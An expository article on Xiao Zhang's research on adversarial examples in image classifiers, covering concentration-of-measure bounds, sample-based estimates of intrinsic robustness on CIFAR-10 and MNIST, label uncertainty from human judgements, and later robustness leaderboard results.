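# Xiao Zhang's research group at CISPA: adversarial robustness and its limits

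## Before 2019: the argument that adversarial examples are inevitable

Xiao Zhang is a computer scientist at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre, where he has been tenure-track faculty since 2022. According to CISPA, he studied mathematics at Tsinghua University, then went to the University of Virginia for a master's in statistics and a doctorate in computer science under David Evans. In his thesis, he studied adversarial examples and how well any classifier could resist them.

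An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defences since Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in the early 2010s, but other researchers quickly broke most of them. By 2018 several groups of theorists suspected that the problem was unavoidable for many kinds of data. They argued that if a classifier makes a noticeable share of mistakes on ordinary inputs, then almost every input must be close to one it gets wrong, however it was built or trained.

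### From the error region to a lower bound

The argument needs only a few definitions. Let μ be the probability distribution that produces the inputs, f the classifier, and f\* the ground truth, a function that gives every possible input its correct label. The risk of f is its ordinary error rate, also called clean error:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[f(x) \neq f^*(x)\right].$$

The attacker sees an input x and may replace it with any x′ within distance ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one states how to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value; under the ℓ2 norm it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. A common ℓ∞ budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The adversarial risk is the probability that an input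 lies within ε of a point the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\exists\, x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq f^*(x')\right].$$

With ε = 0 this is just the risk.

The same quantities can be described in terms of regions of input space. The error region E is the set of inputs that f mislabels, so the risk is the probability of landing in E, written μ(E). An attacker with budget ε succeeds on x exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x. These inputs make up the ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, which is E plus a border of width ε around it. The adversarial risk is therefore μ(E_ε), and a classifier's vulnerability depends on how much E grows when it is expanded by ε.

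Some sets grow more than others. The concentration function records the slowest growth available:

$$h(\mu, \alpha, \epsilon) = \inf\left\{\mu(A_\epsilon) : \mu(A) \ge \alpha\right\},$$

the smallest probability that an ε-expansion can have, over all sets A of probability at least α. The error region is one of the sets in this competition if we put α equal to the classifier's risk, and it cannot do better than the best of them. Hence

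$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(f) = \mu(E_\epsilon) \ge h(\mu, \mathrm{Risk}(f), \epsilon).$$

The right-hand side depends on the classifier only through its error rate. A bigger network or a better training method can change where the errors fall, but the bound holds even for the best possible arrangement of them. If h is close to 1 for a distribution μ even when α and ε are small, then every classifier with a small but nonzero error rate is vulnerable to small perturbations on almost all inputs. This property of μ is called concentration of measure, and it is common in high dimensions.

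### Spheres, bit strings and the general theorem

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) started this line of work with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their inputs were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point came from. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving only along the sphere, so that every point they tried was a valid input with the same true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

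Their theorem explains how this can happen. For a given error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the piece of the sphere that a flat cut slices off. But nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks, so a cap that holds even 1% of the area has to reach almost to the equator, and most of the sphere is then near it. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n, where n is the dimension and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 1% error in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three quite different designs on this task. Wherever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit, so the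 networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi found the same pattern with Gaussian data. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found it with uniformly random strings of n bits, where the attacker can flip some of the bits. If a classifier errs on 1% of strings, about 1.17√n flips raise its adversarial risk to 50%, and twice as many raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips.

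Each of these proofs relied on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that identifies the slowest-growing sets in one particular space. The same three Virginia researchers then did without one. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that any concentrated space will do. (Mahmoody later sat on Zhang's thesis committee, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Congratulations, Dr. Zhang!*)

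The textbook notion of concentration concerns only sets that hold at least half the probability, and an error region is usually far smaller. Their proof handles these smaller regions by contradiction. Suppose the classifier's risk is α, and that expanding any set of probability at least one half by a distance b covers more than 1 − α of the space. Suppose also that the b-expansion of the error region has probability at most one half. The points outside that expansion then have probability at least one half, so expanding them by b leaves less than α uncovered. The error region has probability α, so it must overlap this second expansion. Some error would then lie within b of a point that is farther than b from every error, which is a contradiction. A budget of b must therefore push the adversarial risk above one half. The enlarged error region now holds more than half the probability, so expanding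 it by b again takes the risk close to 1.

The theorem covers spheres, Gaussians, the unit cube and any list of independent components in which the attacker may replace a few. When such a space is scaled so that typical distances are about 1, the perturbation the attacker needs shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem is more general than the isoperimetric proofs, but its constants are looser. Mahloujifar and colleagues also used the same tool to show that an attacker who replaces roughly √m of m training examples with other correctly labelled ones can make a deterministic learning algorithm fail almost every time, provided it already had a modest chance of failing.

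### A worked example

The Gaussian case is the easiest to calculate. Each of the n coordinates of an input is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and the budget is measured in ℓ2 distance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that among sets of a given area in the plane, a disc grows slowest. Among sets of a given Gaussian probability, a half space does, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Borell in 1975.

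With that in hand the concentration function takes two lines. A Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so take the half space of points whose first coordinate is at most t. Its probability is Φ(t), and setting this equal to α gives t = Φ⁻¹(α). Expanding it by ε just slides the boundary along to t + ε. Therefore

$$h(\mu, \alpha, \epsilon) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \epsilon\right).$$

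For a classifier with 5% error and a budget of ε = 1, Φ⁻¹(0.05) ≈ −1.645. Adding 1 gives −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) ≈ 0.26, so at least 26% of inputs have an error within distance 1. A budget of 2 raises this minimum to 64%, and a budget of 3 raises it to 91%. The risk is higher if the classifier's 5% error is split between two opposite ends of the distribution. The error region then expands from two boundaries instead of one, and the adversarial risk at ε = 1 is about 34%.

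People attribute this effect to high dimensions. The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but it determines the typical size of the inputs. A typical point of this distribution has length about √n, which is 55 for n = 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A shift of length 3 changes such an input by about 5%, and it is enough to reach an error from nine inputs in ten.

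In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) defined intrinsic robustness as the highest adversarial robustness (1 minus the adversarial risk) that any classifier in a given family can reach. They chose the family of all classifiers with risk at least α, for which the intrinsic robustness is exactly 1 − h(μ, α, ε). This is because any set A can be an error region, since some function is wrong on A and right everywhere else. In the Gaussian example, the intrinsic robustness is 74%. Finding a classifier that attains it with a learning algorithm is a separate and probably much harder problem.

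### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem ties adversarial risk to ordinary error, so it doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable for a perfect classifier. If a classifier makes no errors, its error region is empty, the expansion of an empty set is empty, and the adversarial risk is zero. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on the spheres, one whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. With one million, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 coefficients that set the ellipsoid's shape were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, and it had adversarial examples. The theorem also proves only that errors exist near inputs. An error may lie within ε of an input even if no attacker has the computing power to find it.

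A perfect classifier is automatically safe under the definition above, but most experimental work uses a different one. In that work, an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer on the changed input x′ differs from the true label of the original x, rather than from the true label of x′. Diochnos and colleagues showed that the two definitions agree if every change within the budget preserves the true label, which is a reasonable assumption for small changes to ordinary photographs. If some small change does turn one class into another, a perfect classifier will correctly change its answer, and the usual definition will count that as a successful attack.

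A third definition is based only on whether the prediction changes, regardless of the correct answer. This can be badly misleading. Suppose the correct rule accepts a random bit string when 10 particular bits are all 1, and a classifier has learned a stricter rule that requires those 10 and 90 others to be 1. The classifier looks very robust under this definition, since changing its answer takes about 50 flips on average. But it takes only about 5 flips to make it wrong, because setting the 10 relevant bits to 1 changes the correct answer to "accept" while the classifier still rejects.

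The largest gap in the argument is its premise that the data are concentrated. In 2018 nobody had shown this for photographs or speech, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left the case of images to future work. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, still judges that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data of at least one class sit almost entirely inside a region of exponentially small volume, and that one does exist if every class has a region of its own, well clear of the others. They also call such data "concentrated", meaning that the data occupy very little of the available space, which makes robustness possible. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure,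 in which sets grow quickly under expansion and robustness is ruled out.

Gilmer and colleagues had already seen a sign that real images might not fit the premise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they built a half space along the direction in which the images vary most. It held 1% of the images, and the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the half space was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The half space showed that errors on these digits could lie about five times farther away than the network's did, although it was not the error region of any trained model. From 2019, Zhang and his Virginia colleagues set out to test the premise systematically on image data.

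## 2019 to 2021: measuring whether image data are concentrated

Applying the concentration theorem to photographs requires the value of h for the distribution they come from. Researchers have only samples from that distribution, not a formula for it. Also, h is a minimum over every subset of a space with thousands of dimensions, too many to check. In the 2019 paper that defined intrinsic robustness, Mahloujifar and colleagues worked around both problems by using a sample of images in place of the distribution and searching only among sets of simple shape.

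### Boxes and balls

One can estimate the probability of a set by the share of sample images that fall inside it. This fails if the search may use any set, because the set can then be fitted to the sample. For example, the set could consist of just 5% of the sample points and nothing else. In high dimensions the other points are almost never within a small ε of these, so expanding the set by ε adds no sample points and the estimate of h is 5%. The estimate would also be 5% for a sample from the Gaussian distribution in the worked example, where the true value is 26%.

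The remedy is to search a family of sets, G, for which the sample shares are reliable. Mahloujifar and colleagues measure reliability with a complexity penalty φ(m, δ). This is a bound on the probability that, in a sample of m points, some set in G has a share that differs from its true probability by δ or more. The estimate depends on two shares, one for the set and one for its expansion, so the family of expansions needs a small penalty φ_ε as well. Write μ̂ for the sample and h(·, G) for the minimum over sets in G only. Then

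$$h(\mu, \alpha - \delta, \epsilon, G) - \delta \;\le\; h(\hat\mu, \alpha, \epsilon, G) \;\le\; h(\mu, \alpha + \delta, \epsilon, G) + \delta$$

with probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ_ε).

The condition on expansions rules out some obvious choices. A neural network can describe almost any region, but nobody knew how complex such regions become when expanded. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried networks anyway, and the regions they found did much worse on new images than on the training images. By contrast, a ball expanded by ε is a larger ball, and expanding the outside of a box by ε under the ℓ∞ norm gives the outside of a box that is smaller by ε on every side. So they searched unions of T balls for ℓ2, and complements of unions of T hyperrectangles (n-dimensional boxes) for ℓ∞.

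Their convergence theorem shows that as the number of shapes T grows, the minimum over the restricted family converges with probability 1 to the true h over all sets. The theorem requires at least T⁴ sample points, and h must be continuous in α at the chosen value. This works because enough boxes or balls can approximate any region, and the growing sample keeps the shares reliable. But the theorem gives no error bound for any particular T, and it applies only to the exact minimum, and finding that is a combinatorial problem too hard to solve.

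They therefore used a heuristic. For ℓ∞, they ranked the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, took the densest fraction q, and grouped those images into T clusters with k-means. They put a box around each cluster, widened every box by ε, and made everything outside the widened boxes the error region. Expanding that region by ε brings it back to the edges of the original boxes, so it still excludes the dense clusters. They then searched over q to find the most robust region that still held at least a fraction α of the images.

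They compared the results with the networks that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Those networks were produced by adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, the Madry network had an adversarial risk of 10.70%, compared with 8.28% for the best region with a similar error rate. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, the network's adversarial risk was 52.96% and the region's was 29.21%.

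Because h is a minimum, any region the search finds that holds at least α has an expansion at least as large as h. An imperfect search therefore makes the data look more concentrated than they are, and a better search can only raise the estimated intrinsic robustness. Sampling error could in principle have the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.05, the expanded region held 13.69% of the training images but 18.13% of the test images, so part of its apparent robustness came from fitting the training set. Mahloujifar and colleagues used the test figure, though they also used the test images to choose T.

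The 29.21% figure for CIFAR-10 is cautious, and the real distance between the network and the limit is probably larger. The paper took the small gap on MNIST as a sign that the Madry network was close to its intrinsic limit, but the gap would also be small if the search had missed much better regions.

For ℓ2 attacks they placed the balls one at a time, always choosing the ball that grew least. On CIFAR-10, a region with 5.14% of the test images grew only to 5.83% at ε = 0.4905. On the same data, the half space that Gilmer and colleagues had used on MNIST did about as well, growing from 5.27% to 5.93%, although its single flat boundary makes it less flexible than a set of balls. At twice that ε, it did slightly better than the balls.

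### Images from a generator

The convergence theorem did not show how close a real estimate was to the true value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided the search by assuming a form for the distribution. A generative model turns a vector of random Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. A conditional model has a separate map gᵢ for each class i, so every generated image comes with a label.

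Concentration is easy to calculate for the Gaussian latent vectors, and the remaining problem is to carry the result over to images. For this they used a local Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the generator can stretch distances. If two latent vectors are a small distance t apart, their images are at most Lt apart. They required this to hold around all but a fraction δ of latent vectors. An error within ε/L of a latent vector then produces an error within ε of its image, so a budget of ε on images is worth at least ε/L among the latent vectors. Applying the Gaussian formula to each class gives

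$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(f) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Risk}_i(f)) + \frac{\epsilon}{L_i}\right) - \delta,$$

where pᵢ is the share of images in class i and Riskᵢ is the error rate on that class.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi had proved a similar bound in 2018 for a single generator covering all classes. Such a generator has to stretch a lot to get from one class to another. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues estimated a constant of 27 for a single generator, compared with 7.8 to 10.3 for separate generators for the digits 0 to 4. With a constant of 27, the older bound on robustness was above 100% for any budget under 3.0, so it set no limit at those budgets.

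For photographs, they used BigGAN, then the leading conditional image generator, to generate 60,000 images from ten classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, trained classifiers on 50,000 of them, which they called ImageNet10, and tested on the rest. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the bound capped robustness at 81.8% for classifiers with at least 15% error, while the best model they trained reached 49.1%. At a budget of 3.0, the figures were 80.0% and 27.8%.

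An L of about 15 reproduces the 81.8% limit on robustness. A budget of 2.0 then corresponds to a distance of only 0.13 among the latent vectors, which raises 15% error to about 18%. Nobody knows how to compute L exactly for a deep network, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by drawing 2,000 random neighbours around each of 1,000 latent vectors and recording the largest stretch. Random neighbours will usually miss the direction of greatest stretch, so this method underestimates L. That makes ε/L too large, the minimum adversarial risk too high, and the computed limit on robustness too low. Correcting it would widen the gap to the trained models, but by at most about three points, because a classifier with 15% error cannot exceed 85% robustness.

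A more serious weakness is that the 81.8% upper bound may be far above what the best possible classifier can achieve. L describes the worst stretching anywhere near a latent vector, but the generator stretches less in most directions, so an attacker may do better than the formula implies. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a lower bound, counting only the adversarial examples that the generator could produce. Correcting a trained classifier's answers on all images the generator cannot produce leaves its error rate unchanged and eliminates all other adversarial examples. The corrected classifier's robustness is therefore a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness.

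The measured lower bounds were far above the same classifiers' ordinary robustness and, especially on ImageNet10, close to the upper bound. Most of the attacks that defeated these classifiers therefore seem to have used images the generator would never make. The lower bounds are also estimates, because an attack that misses some adversarial examples makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and Zhang and colleagues found this attack hard to run well. The results are also for images generated by BigGAN, which may differ from real photographs in ways that affect robustness.

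### Half spaces

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, returned to real images and changed the shape of the sets. They extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, under which half spaces grow slowest, to Gaussians of any shape and to every ℓp norm with p at least 2, including ℓ∞. For a Gaussian ν with covariance matrix Σ and any set E,

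$$\nu(E_\epsilon) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\nu(E)) + \frac{\epsilon}{\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|_p}\right).$$

The denominator is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^{1/2} can lengthen a vector, with lengths measured in ℓp.

The proof uses the fact that the ℓp distance between two points is never more than their ℓ2 distance when p ≥ 2. Every point within a given ℓ2 distance is therefore also within that ℓp distance, so the old inequality still holds for a standard Gaussian under ℓp. Any other Gaussian can be obtained by multiplying a standard one by Σ^{1/2} and shifting it, which lengthens distances by at most the factor in the denominator. They could show that a half space attains the bound in two cases. For a standard Gaussian with p > 2, the half space's boundary must be perpendicular to one of the coordinate axes. For a stretched Gaussian under ℓ2, the half space must face along the direction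 in which the data vary most.

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the inequality gives no value of h for them, but it suggested searching among half spaces. Half spaces also have practical advantages. The ℓp distance from an outside point x to the half space w·x + b ≤ 0 is (w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so one can count the images in the expansion exactly. The expansion is itself a half space, and the number of samples needed no longer grows with the number of shapes.

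The remaining step is to choose the direction w. The data should be widely spread along w, so that few images sit just outside the boundary, and ‖w‖_q should be small. Prescott and colleagues started from the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation they account for. They raised the entries of each component to increasing powers, keeping the signs, which gradually turns the direction towards a coordinate axis. For each candidate direction, they set b so that the half space held a share α of the images, and they kept the half space that grew least.

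Even a region this crude can be robust. Suppose a classifier errs only on the darkest 5% of photographs. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower an image's average pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, so only images that were already nearly that dark are at risk.

They first tested the method on 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the true value of h is known, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1. For α = 0.5, the true value is 84.13%, and the search found a half space whose expansion had a measure of 84.18%. The boxes used in the 2019 method gave 100%. For α = 0.05, the true value is 25.95%, and the half spaces gave 26.37% while the boxes gave 89.75%. The earlier method had greatly overstated concentration on this distribution, as one would expect from a poor search.

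The estimates for images fell too. The table gives the adversarial risk of the best region each method found, measured on test images under ℓ∞. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | α | ε | Boxes: Mahloujifar and colleagues | Half spaces: Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
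| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.2 | 14.82% | 6.82% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimated adversarial risk of the best possible classifier with 5% error fell from 18.1% to 6.3%, and the estimated intrinsic robustness rose from about 82% to 93.7%. The MNIST result shows that the Madry network was not close to its limit, contrary to the earlier reading. A half space containing 1.25% of the images expands to contain only 1.75% at ε = 0.3, while the network, with 1.20% error, had an adversarial risk of 10.70%.

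To explain why a simpler family did better, Prescott and colleagues split the total error of an estimate into three parts:

$$h(\mu) - \hat\mu(E_\epsilon) = \underbrace{h(\mu) - h(\mu, G)}_{\text{modelling}} + \underbrace{h(\mu, G) - h(\hat\mu, G)}_{\text{finite sample}} + \underbrace{h(\hat\mu, G) - \hat\mu(E_\epsilon)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Here E is the set that the search returned, and α and ε are the same throughout. The modelling error comes from leaving out sets outside G, and the optimisation error comes from failing to find the best set in G. Neither can be positive, because leaving out or missing a set never lowers a minimum, so both errors overstate concentration. Only the finite-sample error can have either sign. A richer family reduces the modelling error but needs more data and is harder to search. With boxes, the modelling error vanishes in the limit, but on the Gaussian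 test the search returned a set far from the best one. With half spaces, some modelling error may remain on non-Gaussian data however many images one collects.

That remaining error must be small on these benchmarks. A set is part of its own expansion, so h cannot be less than α. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, h must therefore lie between 5% and about 6.3%, apart from sampling noise, and a better search could not lower the estimate by much more than one percentage point. The 2019 paper had concluded that concentration was not the only reason existing classifiers were vulnerable. In 2021, Prescott and colleagues concluded that it was not an important factor on these benchmarks, and the narrow range between α and the estimate supports their conclusion.

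Later progress in training fits this conclusion. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of attacks. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack. The Madry network had about 47% robust accuracy against a different attack. The newer model has 6.4% clean error, so its limit on robust accuracy is slightly below the 93.7% estimated for 5% error. This leaves a gap of about 17 points that concentration does not explain.

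### Whether anyone could train the robust classifier

The robust classifier in these estimates is theoretical, because building it from the region the search found would require knowing the correct label of every possible image. Prescott and colleagues noted that without this knowledge such a classifier "may or may not be learnable". The estimates rule out one reason why robust classifiers might be impossible, but they do not show how to train one.

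Another measurement supports the view that robust classifiers at least exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how far images in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet are from the nearest image of a different class. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the distance was more than twice the usual attack budget, both within the training set and between test and training images. When classes are that far apart, an attacker cannot move two images of different classes to the same point, so a classifier could in principle label all of them correctly under attack. But the measurement covers only the images in the datasets, and new images of different classes could be closer together.

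*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a constructed task in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In the paper's experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. The 17-point gap may therefore come partly from a shortage of data, which measuring concentration would not detect.

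The sample-based searches also choose an error region without using the images' labels. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) set out to correct this omission.

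## 2021 to 2022: adding labels to the estimated limit

The concentration function does not depend on the labels. If someone assigned a random class to every CIFAR-10 image, the concentration estimate would stay the same, even though no learner could do better than guessing on new images. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans argued that an estimate that ignores labels cannot give a realistic limit for a classification task. The limit for classifiers that people can train might be much lower.

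### Errors in the wrong place

Their example has two classes, each a round Gaussian cluster, and a point's true label is the class whose centre is nearer. They proved that under the ℓ2 norm the slowest-growing error region is a half space at the far end of one cluster, away from the other class.

By the Gaussian inequality, a half space grows slowest within each cluster, so the only remaining choice is how to divide the errors between the clusters. Doubling the errors in one cluster less than doubles the size of their expansion, so the total expansion is smallest when a single cluster contains as many of the errors as possible, as it does with the half space at the far end.

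Suppose each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the centres are 4 apart, the error rate is 5% and the budget is 1. The half space then contains 10% of one cluster and almost none of the other. Its expansion covers 39% of that cluster, or 19.5% of all inputs, so the limit on robustness is 80.5%. But a classifier with these errors would correctly label points near the boundary between the classes and mislabel points surrounded by others of their own class. Even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training examples would get those points right.

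A real learner is more likely to put its boundary slightly off centre. The 5% of inputs it misclassifies then fill a strip about 0.74 wide beside the true boundary. The expanded strip covers about 28% of inputs, which leaves a robustness of 72%.

### Label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans wanted to search only among error regions that a trained classifier might plausibly have. They expected classifiers to fail more often on images that people also find hard to label, so they used human disagreement as a guide. Let c(x) be the label that the dataset assigns to image x, and let η_y(x) be the share of human judgements that favour label y. The label uncertainty of the image is

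$$\mathrm{LU}(x) = 1 - \eta_{c(x)}(x) + \max_{y \ne c(x)} \eta_y(x).$$

Suppose 100 people look at a blurred picture that the dataset labels "cat". Sixty call it a cat, 30 a dog and 10 a deer. The picture's label uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the dataset had labelled it "dog", the score would be 1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3. An image scores 0 if everyone agrees with the dataset, 1 if the most popular other label ties with the assigned one, and 2 if everyone agrees on the same different label.

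The label uncertainty of a region E is the average over the inputs in it. Zhang and Evans added a minimum value γ for this average to the old problem:

$$\min_E\; \mu(E_\epsilon) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(E) \ge \alpha \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{LU}(E) \ge \gamma.$$

One minus this minimum is the intrinsic robustness of all classifiers whose error rate is at least α and whose errors have an average label uncertainty of at least γ. When γ = 0, this is the old limit. A higher γ can only leave fewer regions to minimize over, so the limit on robustness either stays the same or falls, by an amount that had to be determined experimentally.

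They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. It contains human soft labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which give the share of people who chose each class. People mostly agreed with the original labels, so more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1 and only about 2% scored above 0.7.

To choose γ, Zhang and Evans measured the label uncertainty of the images that trained networks misclassified. They trained five ordinary networks of different designs and saved copies every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). As a network became more accurate, the average label uncertainty of its remaining errors rose. Adversarially trained networks followed the same pattern. For the leading robust models on RobustBench, the average label uncertainty of the errors was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.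 Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17.

These models fail more often on disputed images, but the average score of the images they got wrong is still low, at 0.23. Since no image can score below 0, at most 23% of the errors can be on images that score 1 or more. On most of the images these models got wrong, the assigned label was still people's most popular choice.

### The new estimate for CIFAR-10

Zhang and Evans added shapes one at a time and kept whichever grew least, as in the 2019 search with balls, and they now used boxes in the same way for ℓ∞. At each step they tried shapes of various sizes centred on every image, and discarded any whose images had an average label uncertainty below γ. Only the test images have soft labels, so they searched on half of them and measured the result on the other half.

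At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best model in their comparison had 66% robust accuracy and about 8% clean error. For classifiers with at least that much clean error, the estimated limit on robust accuracy was about 90% without labels and about 82% with the label constraint. Of the model's 34% error under attack, clean error accounts for about 8 points, concentration for about 2 and the label constraint for about 8, which leaves about 16 unexplained.

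Zhang and Evans concluded that uncertain inputs may explain the vulnerability of robust models more fundamentally than concentration does. The figures at 8% error support that comparison, although neither factor accounts for most of the failures. At 5% error and the same budget, the label constraint made much less difference. These are their average estimates of the limit at 5% error, from five trials per setting:

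| Norm | ε | Limit without labels | Limit with γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At 8/255, the label constraint lowered the limit by only 1.4 points, and the result varied by about a point between trials. The choice of shapes mattered about as much, since the earlier half-space search had found a limit of 93.7% without labels. Labels have a clearer effect at larger budgets, especially under ℓ2.

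### How firm the 82% limit is

The main weakness is the choice of γ. The value 0.17 describes the errors of models that existed in 2021, and future models could make different kinds of errors without contradicting the theory. A classifier whose errors had an average label uncertainty of 0.10 would fall outside the family, and only the older limit of about 90% would apply to it. The training experiments are some evidence against such a classifier, because label uncertainty rose as networks improved. But those networks were trained in similar ways, so the trend may not hold for other methods.

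Zhang and Evans described 82% as roughly the most robustness one can hope for at that error rate. The true limit for this family may be higher than this estimate, because the search may have missed more robust regions. The search also applied the threshold to each box separately, while the definition only requires the whole region to average at least γ. This excluded some permissible regions, which could have lowered the estimate but not raised it.

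There is also a sampling problem. Zhang and Evans proved that, with high probability, the label uncertainty measured on a sample differs from the true value by at most

$$\frac{4\delta + \delta_\eta}{\alpha - \delta},$$

where δ is the accuracy with which the sample gives the probabilities of regions, and δ_η is the average error in the human soft labels. Even with perfect soft labels, a 5% error rate and a δ of half a percentage point, this guarantees the score only to within 0.44, more than twice the threshold itself. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not establish that for a sample of this size.

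The 2019 estimate of the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which used boxes, was also about 82%, but the agreement is a coincidence. It was for 5% error, had no label constraint, and was low because the search was poor.

The method also needs human soft labels, which most datasets lack. Zhang and Evans tried to replace them with confident learning, a technique that uses a trained network's probabilities to find likely labelling mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the images it flagged corresponded only weakly to the ones people found uncertain.

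### Refusing to answer

If classifiers fail more often on disputed images, they might do better by declining to label them. Zhang and Evans tested this on a robust network that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019. Declining to label the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7 raised the network's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%.

Refusing 2% of images could have raised accuracy under attack to at most 60.7%, and only if the network would have got every refused image wrong under attack. The score was a good guide to which images to refuse, since the network would have classified only about 15% of them correctly under attack, compared with 59.5% of all images. But the gain is less than one percentage point, and an attacker could still fool the network on nearly 40% of the remaining images. The test also relied on human judgements of each image,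 which a working system would not have for new images.

### Robust models and human judges since 2022

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly since then. In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Bunzel reported 75.28% for a modified version of the same network, but a stronger attack reduces that to 73.10%. With the corrected figure, concentration leaves about 19 points of the gap unexplained instead of 17.

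The leaderboard does not list every model. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a vision transformer rather than the convolutional networks that dominate the list, and trained it on both real and artificially generated images.

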